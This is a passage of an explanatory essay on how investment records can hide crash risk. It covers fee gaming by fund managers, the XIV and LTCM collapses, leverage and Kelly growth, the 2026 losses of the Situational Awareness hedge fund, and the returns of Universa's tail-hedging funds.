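A penalty large enough to keep out imitators also keeps out skilled managers. Suppose the manager has to deposit $10 million and forfeits it if the fund crashes. An imitator of the 3% record has a 26% chance of losing the deposit, and so needs a fee of at least $3.4 million when the fund does not crash to break even. But a skilled manager could have used that $10 million to earn an extra $3.4 million over the ten years, so she will not accept a lower fee either.

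This last result assumes that the imitator cares only about the expected gain. Most people would want much more than $3.4 million to accept a 26% chance of losing $10 million, so in practice a penalty can deter some imitators. The argument is also only about what managers could do. Foster and Young mention research that found many hedge funds investing in shares had returns like those of put sellers, but they add that this doesn't prove the managers intended it.

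In *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* (2010), Foster and Young conclude that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers using returns alone. Postponed bonuses and clawbacks of earlier pay after a loss leave room for gaming unless investors can also see the fund's positions and strategy.

### The collapse of XIV

Investors in XIV had most of that information and still lost nearly everything. XIV was a note that the bank Credit Suisse issued and anyone could buy on the stock exchange. Its value depended on futures contracts that let traders bet on the future level of the VIX, an index of how much volatility option prices imply for the S&P 500 over the next month. When an index of short-term VIX futures fell by 1% in a day, XIV rose by 1%, and vice versa. Holders were in effect selling insurance against market turbulence.

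XIV, an exchange-traded note (ETN), mostly rose in value from 2010 to early 2018, with sharp drops in 2011, 2015 and 2016, according to the US Second Circuit appeals court's opinion in *Set Capital LLC v. Credit Suisse Group AG* (2021), which takes its facts from the investors' complaint. The sales documents warned that "the long term expected value of your ETNs is zero" and described XIV as a tool for short-term trading. Many buyers took more notice of its past gains. BloombergQuint's *The Day The Vix Doubled* describes a professional volatility trader who became more interested in XIV after an Uber driver, who thought it was a company, recommended it to him. In January 2018, investors put a record $1.7 billion into XIV and a similar fund, according to InvestmentNews' *Tiny vol products helped fuel market's slump*.

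On 5 February 2018 the S&P 500 fell by 4.1%. XIV, a Credit Suisse note, dropped from $108.37 to $72.59 during normal trading hours, and then to about $4 in the 15 minutes after the market closed. Credit Suisse ended the note and paid $5.99 per unit to holders, who had lost about $1.8 billion in total.

The loss was so large because of how these products worked. *The equity market turbulence of 5 February* (2018), an analysis by the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, explains that issuers of products like XIV had to buy VIX futures after volatility rose, to cover losses on the futures they had sold. Issuers of products that bet on higher volatility also had to buy, to keep their exposure at a fixed multiple of their assets. Both groups of issuers bought near the end of the day, and other traders, who knew this, started bidding up prices beforehand, which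 forced the issuers to buy even more. In the minute at 16:08, traders exchanged about 116,000 contracts, a quarter of the whole market.

XIV's own history was a poor guide to such a day. In their complaint, the investors estimated from past data that a 4% fall in the S&P 500 should have raised the price of VIX futures by 15% to 25%. Instead, the price nearly doubled. Much of XIV's record came from a time when fewer people were making this bet. Outstanding VIX futures contracts grew from about 180,000 in 2011 to 590,000 in 2017. The good record attracted more money, which made the eventual loss larger.

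The investors accuse Credit Suisse of deliberately destroying the note's value by buying futures. In February 2025 a judge allowed them to sue as a group for market manipulation, but not for misrepresentation, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Credit Suisse Volatility Index Investors Get Added Class Status* (2025).

### A fair premium or an illusion

Selling insurance is also a legitimate business. Lo points out that reinsurers, which insure other insurers, take on catastrophe risk every day. They study how large the losses could be and hold capital to pay for them. Investors have good reason to pay more for a put than it will return on average, because it pays out when their other investments have fallen. The extra compensates the seller for taking losses at such times, and someone with secure savings and no debts may sensibly want to earn it.

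But this reward is not alpha by Cochrane and Moskowitz's standard if an investor can earn it with a simple rule like Lo's. The benchmark for a fund that sells insurance should therefore include a mechanical put-selling strategy with the same exposure to a crash.

A record without a loss is weak evidence that the premium is high enough. If the invented fund's monthly chance of a loss were 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 100, it would earn a generous 0.5% a month above cash on average, but ten years without a loss would be only 1.8 times as likely.

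A more useful comparison is between the price of the insurance and the history of the market it covers. The seller of Lo's first put received $4.625 and would have had to pay about $50 after a 20% fall. If that were the only kind of payout, the seller would break even with one such fall every 11 quarters. Suppose we estimate from a long history of the index that such a fall happens once every 40 quarters. The expected payout is then about $1.26, and the seller keeps $3.37 on average. Estimates of rare events are rough, but such falls could be three times as common as estimated and the seller would still profit on average.

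A fund's own returns can help reveal the risk of large losses if they include some market falls. Using monthly data from January 1996 to November 1999, Lo estimated separate betas for rising and falling markets. For an index of hedge funds that held emerging-market shares, beta was 0.16 when the S&P 500 rose and 1.49 when it fell. Like a put seller, these funds gained little when the American market rose but lost heavily when it fell. An investor who saw only the rising months might have thought the funds were almost independent of the market.

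Finally, an insurer has to be able to pay its claims. A seller with $10 million who kept enough cash to cover Lo's first puts even if the index fell to zero could have sold about 277 contracts instead of 2,300. The premium would have been 1.3% of capital for the quarter instead of 11%, and a 20% fall in the index would have cost 13% of capital instead of all of it. Capital Decimation Partners' returns were so high largely because it sold about eight times as many puts as it could fully cover.

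## How leverage turns a winning record into ruin

A fund can expose itself to rare large losses without using options, by buying ordinary shares with enough borrowed money. Its leverage, L, is the value of its holdings divided by its own capital. A fund with $100 million of capital that borrows $300 million and buys $400 million of shares has a leverage of 4.

### Margin calls and forced sales

Hedge funds usually borrow from prime brokers, the departments of large banks that lend to them and hold their securities as collateral. Suppose the broker requires the fund's capital to be at least a quarter of its holdings. If falling prices push capital below that level, the broker makes a margin call, and the fund has to add cash or sell holdings. The table shows such a fund, in millions of dollars, as prices fall twice and then fully recover.

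| | Holdings | Debt | Capital | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 400 | 300 | 100 | 4 |
| Shares fall 10% | 360 | 300 | 60 | 6 |
| Fund sells 120 | 240 | 180 | 60 | 4 |
| Shares fall another 10% | 216 | 180 | 36 | 6 |
| Fund sells 72 | 144 | 108 | 36 | 4 |
| Shares return to their first price | 178 | 108 | 70 | 2.5 |

An investor without debt would have lost nothing. The leveraged fund lost 30% because it sold shares at low prices and held fewer when prices recovered.

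The damage is worse if the fund is large enough to move prices. If the first sale is at 10% below the market price, the fund has to sell $200 million of shares instead of $120 million to get its leverage back to 4, and its capital falls to $40 million. Traders who guess what it owns can also sell first, which brings the next margin call sooner.

### How much leverage is too much

Even without margin calls, there is a point beyond which more borrowing makes money grow more slowly. If shares return r above cash in a short period, the fund earns about L × r above cash, and its money is multiplied by 1 + Lr relative to cash. Compounding multiplies these factors together, so the growth rate is the average of their logarithms:

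ln(1 + Lr) ≈ Lr − L²r²/2

The average of r is the expected return above cash, μ. Over short periods, the average of r² is almost exactly the variance, σ². This gives

growth rate above cash = Lμ − L²σ²/2

The gain rises in proportion to leverage, but the loss from volatility rises with the square of leverage. The next table uses a μ of 8% a year and a σ of 20%.

| Leverage | Average yearly return above cash | Growth rate above cash | Median value of $100 after ten years, relative to cash | Sudden fall that wipes out the capital |
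|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 6% | $182 | 100% |
| 2 | 16% | 8% | $223 | 50% |
| 3 | 24% | 6% | $182 | 33% |
| 4 | 32% | 0% | $100 | 25% |
| 5 | 40% | −10% | $37 | 20% |

Growth peaks at a leverage of μ/σ², which is 2 here, and falls to zero at twice that level. In 1956, John Kelly, a scientist at Bell Labs, worked out the general rule for the best size of a bet.

At a leverage of 4, the average return still looks excellent, but a few very lucky investors account for most of it. If luck follows a bell curve, investors' money grows on average about 25-fold relative to cash over ten years, but only one investor in ten does that well. Half fall behind cash, and 18% lose at least nine-tenths of their money relative to cash. Such a fund can still have a superb record for a while. It has a 17% chance of at least tripling its investors' money in two years.

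The formula understates the danger of leverage, because it assumes that prices move in small steps and that the fund can adjust its position after each one. At a leverage of 4, the one-day fall of 20.5% in October 1987 would have cost a fund 82% of its capital.

Managers also have to estimate μ, often from their own record. If the true μ is 4% instead of 8%, growth peaks at a leverage of 1 and is zero at 2. A manager who mistakes a lucky record for skill will therefore borrow too much, even when using the right formula.

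### Taleb's ruin argument

In *Skin in the Game* (2018), Taleb compares 100 people who each spend a day gambling at a casino with one person who gambles there on 100 days. One of the 100 going bust doesn't stop the others from playing, but if the single gambler goes bust on day 28, he can't play the remaining days. The average result across many people at one time can therefore differ from what one person experiences over time. Physicists call such a process non-ergodic.

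Suppose a strategy gains 20% in 24 years out of 25, on average, and loses everything in the other. Its expected return is 15% a year. After 25 years, 64% of the investors who stayed with it have nothing, while the rest have gained 20% every year and multiplied their money by 95. The average across all investors is 34 times the starting sum, although none of them gets that result.

Economists reply that they have long had a theory for this. Jason Doctor, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang made this argument in *Nature Physics* in 2020, in a reply to Ole Peters, a physicist whose work Taleb draws on. Since Daniel Bernoulli in 1738, economists have assumed that people care about the expected *utility* of money, and that each extra dollar matters less to someone who already has a lot. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, maximising expected utility means maximising the growth rate, and ruin is infinitely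 bad.

Investors can also be more cautious than that. If ρ measures an investor's dislike of risk, as it does in the manipulation-proof score, the best leverage is μ/(ρσ²). With the figures in the table, that is 2 when ρ is 1 and two-thirds when ρ is 3.

The economists are right that their theory can account for the casino example. But it takes the investor's tastes as given, so it would allow a leverage of 4 for someone with a ρ of 0.5. It is also of little help with a fund whose manager sets the leverage on other people's money and keeps a fifth of the gains. Taleb's argument is most useful against quoting an average return without the chance of ruin, which is a mistake under either approach.

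### Long-Term Capital Management

Robert Merton, who derived the rule with ρ in 1969, was later a partner in the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM). John Meriwether, a former head of bond trading at Salomon Brothers, started the fund in 1994. Myron Scholes, who shared the 1997 Nobel prize in economics with Merton, was also a partner.

LTCM looked for pairs of bonds that were nearly identical but had slightly different prices. It bought the cheaper bond and sold the dearer one short, which means that it sold borrowed bonds and hoped to buy them back for less. When the prices converged, it made a profit. The gaps were tiny, so LTCM borrowed heavily to make them worth pursuing. Its returns after fees, from Roger Lowenstein's history *When Genius Failed* (2000), were:

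| Period | Return | Value of $100 invested at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 (ten months) | 20% | $120 |
| 1995 | 43% | $171 |
| 1996 | 41% | $241 |
| 1997 | 17% | $282 |
| 1998, to the rescue in September | −92% | $23 |

At the start of 1998, LTCM had about $125 billion of assets and $4.7 billion of capital, a leverage ratio of about 27. A fall of less than 4% in the value of its assets, without a matching gain on its short positions, would have wiped out its capital. The partners had recently returned $2.7 billion to outside investors without shrinking the fund's positions to match, which raised its leverage.

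In August 1998 Russia defaulted on part of its debt. Investors around the world rushed into the safest and most easily traded bonds, and the price gaps that LTCM had bet would narrow widened together instead. The fund lost 44% that month. It couldn't sell quickly without moving prices further against itself, and by the end of August its leverage was above 50 to 1. In September, 14 banks put in about $3.6 billion in exchange for 90% of the fund.

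Most of the gaps later closed, and the banks got their money back with a small profit. So the trades were mostly sound, but the fund did not have enough capital to wait. Its four good years had shown that the gaps usually closed, but gave almost no evidence of how wide they could get first.

### Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the hedge fund Situational Awareness in July 2024. He had never managed money before, according to the CNBC report *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026). He had just published a 165-page essay, also called *Situational Awareness*, which argued that AI as capable as people could arrive within years and would need vast amounts of computing power and electricity. The fund bought shares in data centre operators, memory chip makers and power suppliers, and shorted software stocks. It also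 bought a private stake in the AI developer Anthropic.

On 24 July 2026, Aschenbrenner told investors in a letter that the fund had gained 439% in the first half of the year and 1,551% since launch. Drawing on *Financial Times* reporting, Powell notes in *AI investing risk* that these were Aschenbrenner's own unaudited figures. The letter also invited investors to add money on 1 August.

Four of the fund's largest disclosed holdings fell by more than 35% in July, while software shares it had sold short rose sharply, according to CNBC's Faber (2026), in *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses*. In *The Wall Street Journal*'s account, relayed by Roytburg (2026) in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, rival traders then worked out what the fund owned and bet against it. Banks demanded more collateral, and the fund's sales to meet those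 demands pushed prices down further.

On 30 July, Citadel, Ken Griffin's investment firm, bought most of the public shares the fund held, at more than 10% below market value. Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy (2026) reported in the *Journal* article *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness's Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* that Citadel took only the part the fund had financed with borrowed money. The fund repaid its lenders and kept its stake in Anthropic, worth about $5 billion. Shares it had owned rose once news of the sale came out.

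Reports of the fund's leverage don't quite agree. Son gives "as much as 400%". Roytburg writes that the fund was leveraged three to four times, but also that it borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of capital, which would mean leverage of four to five times.

The size of the loss is a rough check on the reported leverage. A fund with four times its capital in shares that fell by 35% would have lost 140% of its capital if it had sold nothing. Situational Awareness lost 67% in July, about as much as a fund with leverage of 1.9 would have lost on the same shares. The difference may arise because the reported ratio covers only the public shares or counts long and short positions together, or because the fund cut its positions during the month.

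A later letter, dated 24 November, reported a 65% loss after fees for the third quarter and an 88.5% gain for the year to September (Dina, 2026, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'*). These figures are consistent with the earlier letter, because 5.39 × 0.35 is about 1.89. They also imply a gain of about 6% over August and September. By November the fund had stopped borrowing and suspended short selling.

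### Holdings are not returns

In *Nicht schon wieder*, an article on the German site Börse Online, Klotter (2026) put the fund's loss for 2026 at 92%, a figure that apparently comes from the fund's regulatory filings. Large American managers have to publish their US-listed shares and options every quarter, but the filings leave out short positions, debt, private stakes and most foreign shares. When the fund sold shares to Citadel and repaid its banks, its disclosed holdings shrank by far more than its investors' capital.

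The filings can also overstate a fund's size. *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) lists $8.46 billion of put options at the end of March. That figure is the value of the shares the options covered, and the options themselves would have cost far less.

The same problem makes it hard to know how the fund has done since October, when AI shares fell sharply again. At the end of September it held more than $440 million of SharonAI, an Australian computing company whose shares fell 58% the next month, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*, which relays a CNBC report. If the fund kept the whole stake, which the filing doesn't show, it lost about $255 million, or 2.5% of the roughly $10 billion it managed. Its result probably depends more on Anthropic, which made up about half of the fund's value.

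### What investors received

A fund's published return is time-weighted, which means it compounds the return of each period and ignores how much money the fund held at the time. An investor's own return depends heavily on when they joined. The table uses the returns in the fund's letters.

| $100 invested | Value at the end of June 2026 | Value at the end of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At launch, in July 2024 | $1,651 | $578 |
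| On 1 January 2026 | $539 | $189 |
| On 1 July 2026 | $100 | $35 |

Anyone who joined after the fund had passed a gain of 88.5% for the year was behind at the end of September.

The money-weighted return accounts for these dates. It is the single rate at which all of an investor's deposits would have grown to the final value. Suppose an investor had $100 in the fund in January and added $120 on 1 July. At the end of July the fund was up about 80% for the year, so the first deposit was worth $180, but the second had shrunk to $40. The investor had put in $220 and still had $220, so the money-weighted return was zero.

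One large investor, the trading firm Jane Street, reported such a result, saying that the July losses left its stake flat for the year (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026, *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month*). The article doesn't explain why this differs from the fund's 80%, but money that Jane Street added during the year could account for the gap. The firm was still ahead over the life of the investment.

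Much of the fund's capital seems to have come in late. The fund had $1.5 billion in October 2025, according to *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into…* (Goldman, 2025) in *Fortune*. A gain of 439% would have turned that into about $8 billion. Yet a 67% loss that left about $10 billion implies a balance of roughly $30 billion at the start of July. Unless the fund's returns in late 2025 were also extraordinary, investors put in most of the capital exposed to the July crash after October. The fund hasn't published the dates and amounts of those deposits, so outsiders can't calculate a money-weighted return for its investors as a group.

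At LTCM, by contrast, the partners returned money to outside investors at the end of 1997, before the crash, so those investors kept that part of their gains.

### A correct thesis or a lucky bet

Aschenbrenner made a forecast about AI, chose shares that would benefit if it came true, and decided how much to bet on them. The fund's return combines the effects of all three.

The forecast is the easiest part to judge, because Aschenbrenner published it before the fund had a record. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog post that checked his predictions in May 2026, found his account more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. That is evidence that he had insight into the technology, but not that the shares were cheap. As Powell points out, knowing where a technology is going is different from knowing what the market has already paid for it.

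The choice of shares is harder to assess. A fair benchmark would be a basket of AI and chip shares with the same leverage, but the fund has published too little about its changing positions for outsiders to build one. Many people without special knowledge of AI made similar bets. Aaron Brown (2026) writes in *Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning* that South Korea's main share index more than doubled in the year to 22 June 2026, and that Korean households borrowed record sums to buy shares in memory chip makers. A household that bought early with borrowed money would also have had very high returns.

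The bets were too large on either reading. Some lenders had seen the danger before July's fall, though *Fortune* called the fall a black swan. At least one prime broker had put the fund on a watch list because its positions were so volatile and concentrated, Powell writes. The bank Jefferies had earlier refused to act as the fund's prime broker because of concerns about its hedging, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, which cites the *Financial Times*.

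Aswath Damodaran, a professor of finance at New York University, mostly favours the view that the thesis was reasonable and the financing was bad. *Damodaran on Situational Awareness* (Knab, 2026) summarises his analysis. Damodaran accepts that Aschenbrenner knows far more about AI than he does, and he doesn't object to leverage itself. He worries about "truncation risk", the danger that debt forces an investor to sell before a correct bet has had time to pay off. He argues that with less leverage, the fund would have had a bad July but survived with its portfolio intact. He doesn't blame Aschenbrenner's youth, because the veterans at LTCM made the same mistake.

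Holding on might not have paid, though. Nebius, one of the fund's largest holdings in the spring, fell 35% in October, so if the fund had kept its old positions and some of its debt, it would soon have faced more margin calls.

Damodaran also partly supports the other reading. He thinks momentum, the tendency of shares that have risen to keep rising for a while, may explain much of the fund's rise and fall. Buying recent winners is a mechanical rule, so its return would not be alpha by Cochrane and Moskowitz's standard. He adds that three warnings were already visible at the peak in June: two years is too short to separate luck from skill, returns that large require leverage, and the usual hedge fund fees encourage managers to take risks.

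To illustrate the second warning, Brown supposes that a portfolio of AI shares had an expected return of 40% a year above cash, with a standard deviation of 50%. The best leverage would then be 0.4 / 0.5², or 1.6, and the fund would typically grow by 17% in six months. A gain of 439% in that time would come less than once in a century, so Brown concludes that nobody achieves it by being smart alone.

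Extending his example shows that such a gain is strong evidence of oversized bets. At a leverage of 3.2, the same portfolio has no long-run growth above cash, yet it is about 19 times as likely to gain at least 439% in half a year as it is at 1.6. Even a manager whose shares have no expected return above cash has a 2% chance of that gain at 3.2, compared with about 0.35% for the skilled manager at the sensible leverage of 1.6.

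The same model gives a rough measure of the evidence in the whole record. Suppose the fund's leverage was always 3.2, and the shares it held had either Brown's 40% advantage over cash or none. The first-half gain multiplies the odds of the advantage by about 2.7, but the result for the nine months to September multiplies them by only 1.7. The full record since launch, over which the fund's first investors made 5.8 times their money, multiplies the odds by about five. It would move an investor who first gave the advantage a 10% probability to about 35%. Even that overstates the evidence for the manager's skill, because an advantage over cash includes whatever the AI boom paid to everyone who held such shares.

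In November, Aschenbrenner was talking to banks about borrowing again and was considering raising more money in 2027. Potential investors can work out how much they would lose in another fall like July's without knowing whether he was skilled or lucky. If the shares the fund holds fell by 35% again, it would lose about half its capital at a leverage of 1.5, and all of it at 3.

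## Funds and forecasters that bet on rare events

Investors who buy the puts that a fund like Capital Decimation Partners sells have the opposite returns, with many small losses and a rare large gain. Taleb recommends this side of the trade and has earned his living from it. In the late 1990s he wanted to start a hedge fund "designed to lose money", as Alexander (2011) puts it in *Universa's Mark Spitznagel Spreads His Wings*. It would lose a little in most months and make far more in a crash.

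### The barbell

For a whole portfolio, Taleb recommends a barbell, with most of the money in the safest assets, the rest in very speculative ones, and nothing in between. In *The Black Swan* he suggests keeping 85% to 90% in something like government bills. This is his way out of the fourth quadrant, because it caps the loss. An investor who puts 90% in bills paying 3% and spends 10% on options can lose at most 7.3% in a year.

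That limit applies to one year at a time. If the investor spends another 10% on options every year and none of them pays off for ten years, only $47 of every $100 is left. A barbell prevents sudden ruin but not a slow loss, so the price of the options still matters.

### What a hedge costs and what it pays

Tail-hedging funds sell a variant of this idea. The client keeps nearly all the money in shares and spends a small part on far out-of-the-money puts.

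Suppose an investor with $100 million in an index fund buys three-month puts on all of it, with a strike 20% below the current price. If the options market implies a volatility of 30% a year, the standard pricing formula gives a cost of about $400,000. Renewing the puts every quarter then costs about $1.6 million a year, or 1.6% of the portfolio. To break even on average, the investor needs

chance of a crash per quarter = cost of the puts / payoff in a crash

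| Fall in the index when the puts expire | Payoff | How often it must happen to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 20% or less | Nothing | |
| 25% | $5 million | Every 3 years |
| 30% | $10 million | Every 6 years |
| 40% | $20 million | Every 12 or 13 years |

Falls this large within a quarter are rare, so a fund usually does better to sell its puts before they expire. If the index drops 20% in the first month and implied volatility doubles to 60%, the puts are worth about $7.8 million under the formula, almost 20 times their cost, even though the index has only just reached the strike. One such month every five years would pay for the programme, but the S&P 500 has had only three clear cases since the 1980s, in 1987, 2008 and 2020. If a fund waits too long to sell, the market may also recover and the puts expire worthless, as would have happened to most buyers in 2020.

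### Empirica and Universa

Taleb and Mark Spitznagel, a former student at New York University, started the tail-hedging fund Empirica in 1999. It lasted about six years, according to Bloomberg's *Why One Firm's 3,612% Return Is Drawing the Ire of Hedge Funds*. Its returns are not public, apart from scattered press figures. Its closure is weak evidence about the strategy, because if a large payoff comes once in ten years on average, a fund has a 55% chance of seeing none in six.

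Spitznagel opened Universa in 2007, just before the financial crisis, with Taleb as an adviser. The firm gained more than 100% in 2008. In August 2015, when share prices fell sharply for a few days, it made about $1 billion in a week, and *The Wall Street Journal* put its return for the year to that point at 20%. It reported gains of 3,612% for March 2020 and 4,144% for the first quarter of that year, according to Trusted Insight (2021).

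Universa returned 100% on capital in April 2025, when American tariff announcements shook the markets, according to one of its investors cited in Hedgeweek's *Black swan hedge fund Universa up 100% amid April volatility, says allocator*. Eastmoney's September 2026 news report *知名黑天鹅基金创始人预言* gives an average return on capital of more than 100% since 2007. Most of these figures describe good months, because news outlets rarely report the months in between.

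### A return on what?

The largest of these percentages are returns on the money tied up in options, not on the client's portfolio. Universa calls its measure the return on "required invested capital".

Brandon Yarckin, the firm's chief operating officer, gave Bloomberg an example in which $5 million of capital protects $1 billion of shares. At that ratio, a gain of 3,612% is $181 million, or 18% of the portfolio, while the 100% gain of April 2025 would be 0.5% of the portfolio. Someone who heard Universa's sales pitch said the firm estimates that its protection costs an average of 1.7% of the protected portfolio a year. At that rate, the April 2025 gain would have covered less than four months of costs.

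Suppose a client had paid that average cost, $17 million a year, for five years before March 2020.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| March gain on the capital at stake that month | 3,612% |
| March gain on the $1 billion portfolio | 18% |
| Five-year profit on all the money spent on protection | 112% |
| Five-year profit on the portfolio | 9.6%, or just under 2% a year |

Boaz Weinstein, who runs a rival hedge fund, complained that Universa is the only firm in the business that reports returns on premiums spent. Six of the eight tail-risk managers Bloomberg interviewed agreed that this measure was not standard.

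The time-weighted return, the conventional measure, can mislead too. In Yarckin's example, the $5 million grows to $205 million in March. The client then withdraws $200 million and loses the remaining $5 million in the recovery. The client has made $195 million, but the time-weighted return for the year would be −100%. The figure in the last row of the table is the most useful because it includes every payment and shows the profit relative to the money the client wanted to protect.

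Eastmoney gives Universa's assets as $20 billion, but in its regulatory filings Universa counts the share-market exposure that clients want to protect, which is much more than the money it holds.

### Can a losing hedge make a portfolio grow faster?

Spitznagel argues that clients should judge the hedge by what it does for the whole portfolio. In a January 2023 letter, he wrote that a portfolio with 98% in the S&P 500 and 2% in Universa would have grown by 11.8% a year over the firm's 15 years, against 9.6% for the index alone. At those rates, $100 would have become about $533 instead of $396. He said the effect was equal to putting 2% in an annuity that paid 114% a year, though another of the firm's letters gives 79%.

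The calculation assumes that the client tops the allocation back up to 2% every quarter. Advisor Perspectives' *Empirical Support for Tail Risk Strategies* (2020) points out that this can cost up to four times the allocation in a year, or 8% of the portfolio.

Large losses reduce compound growth disproportionately, so a hedge that prevents them can raise growth even if the hedge loses money on average. Suppose shares gain 12% in nine years out of ten and lose 40% in the other, while cash earns nothing. Put options bought as a hedge expire worthless in the good years and pay a multiple of their cost in the crash. They would break even on average if they paid ten times their cost.

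| Portfolio | Good year | Crash year | Compound growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shares | +12% | −40% | 5.2% |
| 98% shares, 2% puts that pay 10 times their cost | +10% | −21% | 6.2% |
| 98% shares, 2% puts that pay 7 times | +10% | −27% | 5.3% |
| 98% shares, 2% puts that pay 4 times | +10% | −33% | 4.4% |
| 80% shares, 20% cash | +10% | −32% | 4.5% |

Puts that return seven times their cost when they pay off lose 30% of the premium on average, yet the portfolio grows slightly faster with them than without. If they return only four times their cost, the investor would do better to hold some cash instead. The dispute is therefore about how overpriced real puts are.

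### What AQR found

AQR, an investment firm co-founded by Cliff Asness, has argued for years that out-of-the-money puts on share indices are too expensive. Its researchers found that these puts lost money in every decade of the 35 years or so with good data, despite the crashes of 1987, 2008 and 2020 (quoted in The Irrelevant Investor's *How to Protect Your Portfolio*, 2020). They also compared strategies over bad periods lasting from a week to ten years. According to AMWatch's *An AQR warning and a 3,612% return fire up the black swan*, puts did far better than the other strategies in short crashes but fell behind in bad periods longer than about three years.

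AQR's *Pathetic Protection* compares puts with cash, using simulated portfolios and a published index of shares protected by puts. It finds that puts usually limit losses less well than holding fewer shares and more cash, unless the buyer happens to time them just right. In *Tail Risk Hedging*, the firm's researchers prefer trend-following, or buying markets that have been rising and selling short those that have been falling.

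The cost of protection with put options depends heavily on the strike price. Advisorpedia's *The Cost of Tail Risk Protection* follows an S&P 500 fund that gained 101.5% over ten and a half years. Before trading costs, buying monthly puts would have cut that gain to 12% with a strike 5% below the market, or to 38.5% with a strike 10% below.

Puts also protect poorly against a slow decline, because each new put has a lower strike than the last. In the year to November 2022 the S&P 500 lost 15%, and an investor who bought new one-month puts on it every month lost another 2%, as Haghani and White (2022) show in *Who Wants Protection Like This?*. Universa replies that it aims to pay out only in the worst sell-offs.

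AQR and Universa each sell what they recommend, and their evidence covers different things. AQR tested fixed rules for buying puts, while Universa chooses which options to buy, sells others and decides when to take profits. By Cochrane and Moskowitz's standard, AQR's fixed rules are the benchmark for Universa, and a manager who turned such a costly strategy into a gain of two percentage points a year would have considerable alpha, but most of the evidence for that gain comes from a few weeks.

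### CalPERS ends its hedge

CalPERS, the pension fund for California's state employees, hired Universa and a second firm, LongTail Alpha, in 2017. Ben Meng, who became CalPERS's chief investment officer in January 2019, thought the hedges cost too much. CalPERS gave Universa notice in October 2019 and had closed the position by January 2020. The Universa hedge would have paid more than $1 billion in March, according to Bloomberg's *Calpers Missed a $1 Billion Payday by Scrapping Market Hedge*. CalPERS kept the LongTail hedge until the end of March and made several hundred million dollars on it, though Institutional Investor's *The Inside Story of CalPERS Untimely Tail Hedge Unwind* puts the final payment at perhaps $150 million to $175 million.

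At its largest, the Universa hedge protected about $5 billion of shares, so the missed payoff was roughly 20% of that. Whether a payoff of that size was worth waiting for depends on the hedge's yearly cost, and published estimates of that cost differ tenfold.

| Source of the estimate | Yearly cost, as a share of the amount protected | Years of cost that a 20% payoff would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Dean Curnutt, a risk adviser, on hedges of this kind | 0.5% | 40 |
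| Universa, for its time with CalPERS | 1% to 1.5% | 13 to 20 |
| Universa's average | 1.7% | 12 |
| Meng | 3% to 5% | 4 to 7 |

CalPERS calculated that the two hedges together cost about $140 million in the year to June 2019, which is 2.8% of $5 billion and close to Meng's range. The true percentage is lower, because the $140 million also paid for LongTail's hedge, which protected an additional amount that nobody has published.

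Meng warned against judging the decision by its result, and he was right that a pandemic two months later doesn't show it was a mistake. The quiet years before the pandemic also don't show that the hedge was a bad deal, because if large payoffs come once every 12 years on average, the chance of seeing none between August 2017 and January 2020 is about 80%.

Meng's stronger argument was about size. CalPERS held $200 billion of public shares, and he questioned whether the options market could protect more than $10 billion of them. According to Bloomberg's *Calpers CIO Says His Hedges Worked Better Than Taleb's*, he said the fund's alternatives, including long-term Treasury bonds, had offset $11 billion of losses in the crash. Taleb answered that the same alternatives would have cost $30 billion in earlier years. The alternatives are not dependable insurance either, since long-term Treasuries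 fell along with shares in 2022.

### One or two payoffs in a decade

Investment records usually make selling puts look better than it is and buying them look worse. Suppose a put hedge costs 1.7% of a portfolio a year and pays 20% in a crash. If crashes come every eight years on average, the hedge earns 0.8 percentage points a year. If they come every 20 years, it loses 0.7. The table shows how well ten years of results would distinguish between these two crash rates.

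| Payoffs in ten years | Average result, points a year | Chance if crashes come every 8 years | Chance if every 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.7 | 29% | 61% |
| 1 | +0.3 | 36% | 30% |
| 2 | +2.3 | 22% | 8% |
| 3 or more | +4.3 or better | 13% | 1% |

A decade with one payoff is almost as likely under the bad hedge as under the good one, so it is weak evidence of which hedge an investor holds. Even two payoffs only triple the odds that the hedge is good. More than a quarter of investors in the good hedge would go ten years without a payoff, which is longer than most pension officials keep their jobs.

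Universa's longer record is better evidence, but it began just before one of the worst crises in a century. A client who joined in 2009 had to wait 11 years for a month like March 2020.

### Forecasters who called the crash

People who predict a crash correctly gain a reputation in much the same way. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang tested whether they deserve it in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010). They used a formal model, two laboratory experiments and *The Wall Street Journal*'s twice-yearly survey, in which about 50 economists forecast inflation, interest rates and similar figures. FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011) describes the design. The survey data ran from July 2002 to July 2005, and they classed a forecast or outcome as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average prediction.

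Economists who correctly predicted more extreme outcomes were less accurate overall. The correlation between success with extremes and average error was 0.53. The economist with the most correct extreme predictions, six, had the worst overall record. His forecasts missed by an average of 41.5%, compared with 17.4% for the others, according to Denrell (2013), *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*.

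Forecasters who overreact to weak evidence make more extreme predictions, and so catch more of the extreme events. Suppose a crash happens in one year out of 20, and a warning sign appears before 80% of crashes but also in 10% of other years. After a warning, the chance of a crash is only about 30%. A careful forecaster who has to answer yes or no will therefore always say no, and will be right 95% of the time but never predict a crash. A forecaster who says yes after every warning will predict 80% of crashes but be right only 89.5% of the time.

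A hostile post on the blog Daily Speculations objects that three years of data are not enough and that bold forecasters are bound to have larger errors. The first objection is fair, because the period covers only seven surveys and one surprise in inflation affects every forecaster at once. The second is close to Denrell and Fang's own argument that boldness produces both the hits and the errors, so a few hits are poor evidence of insight.

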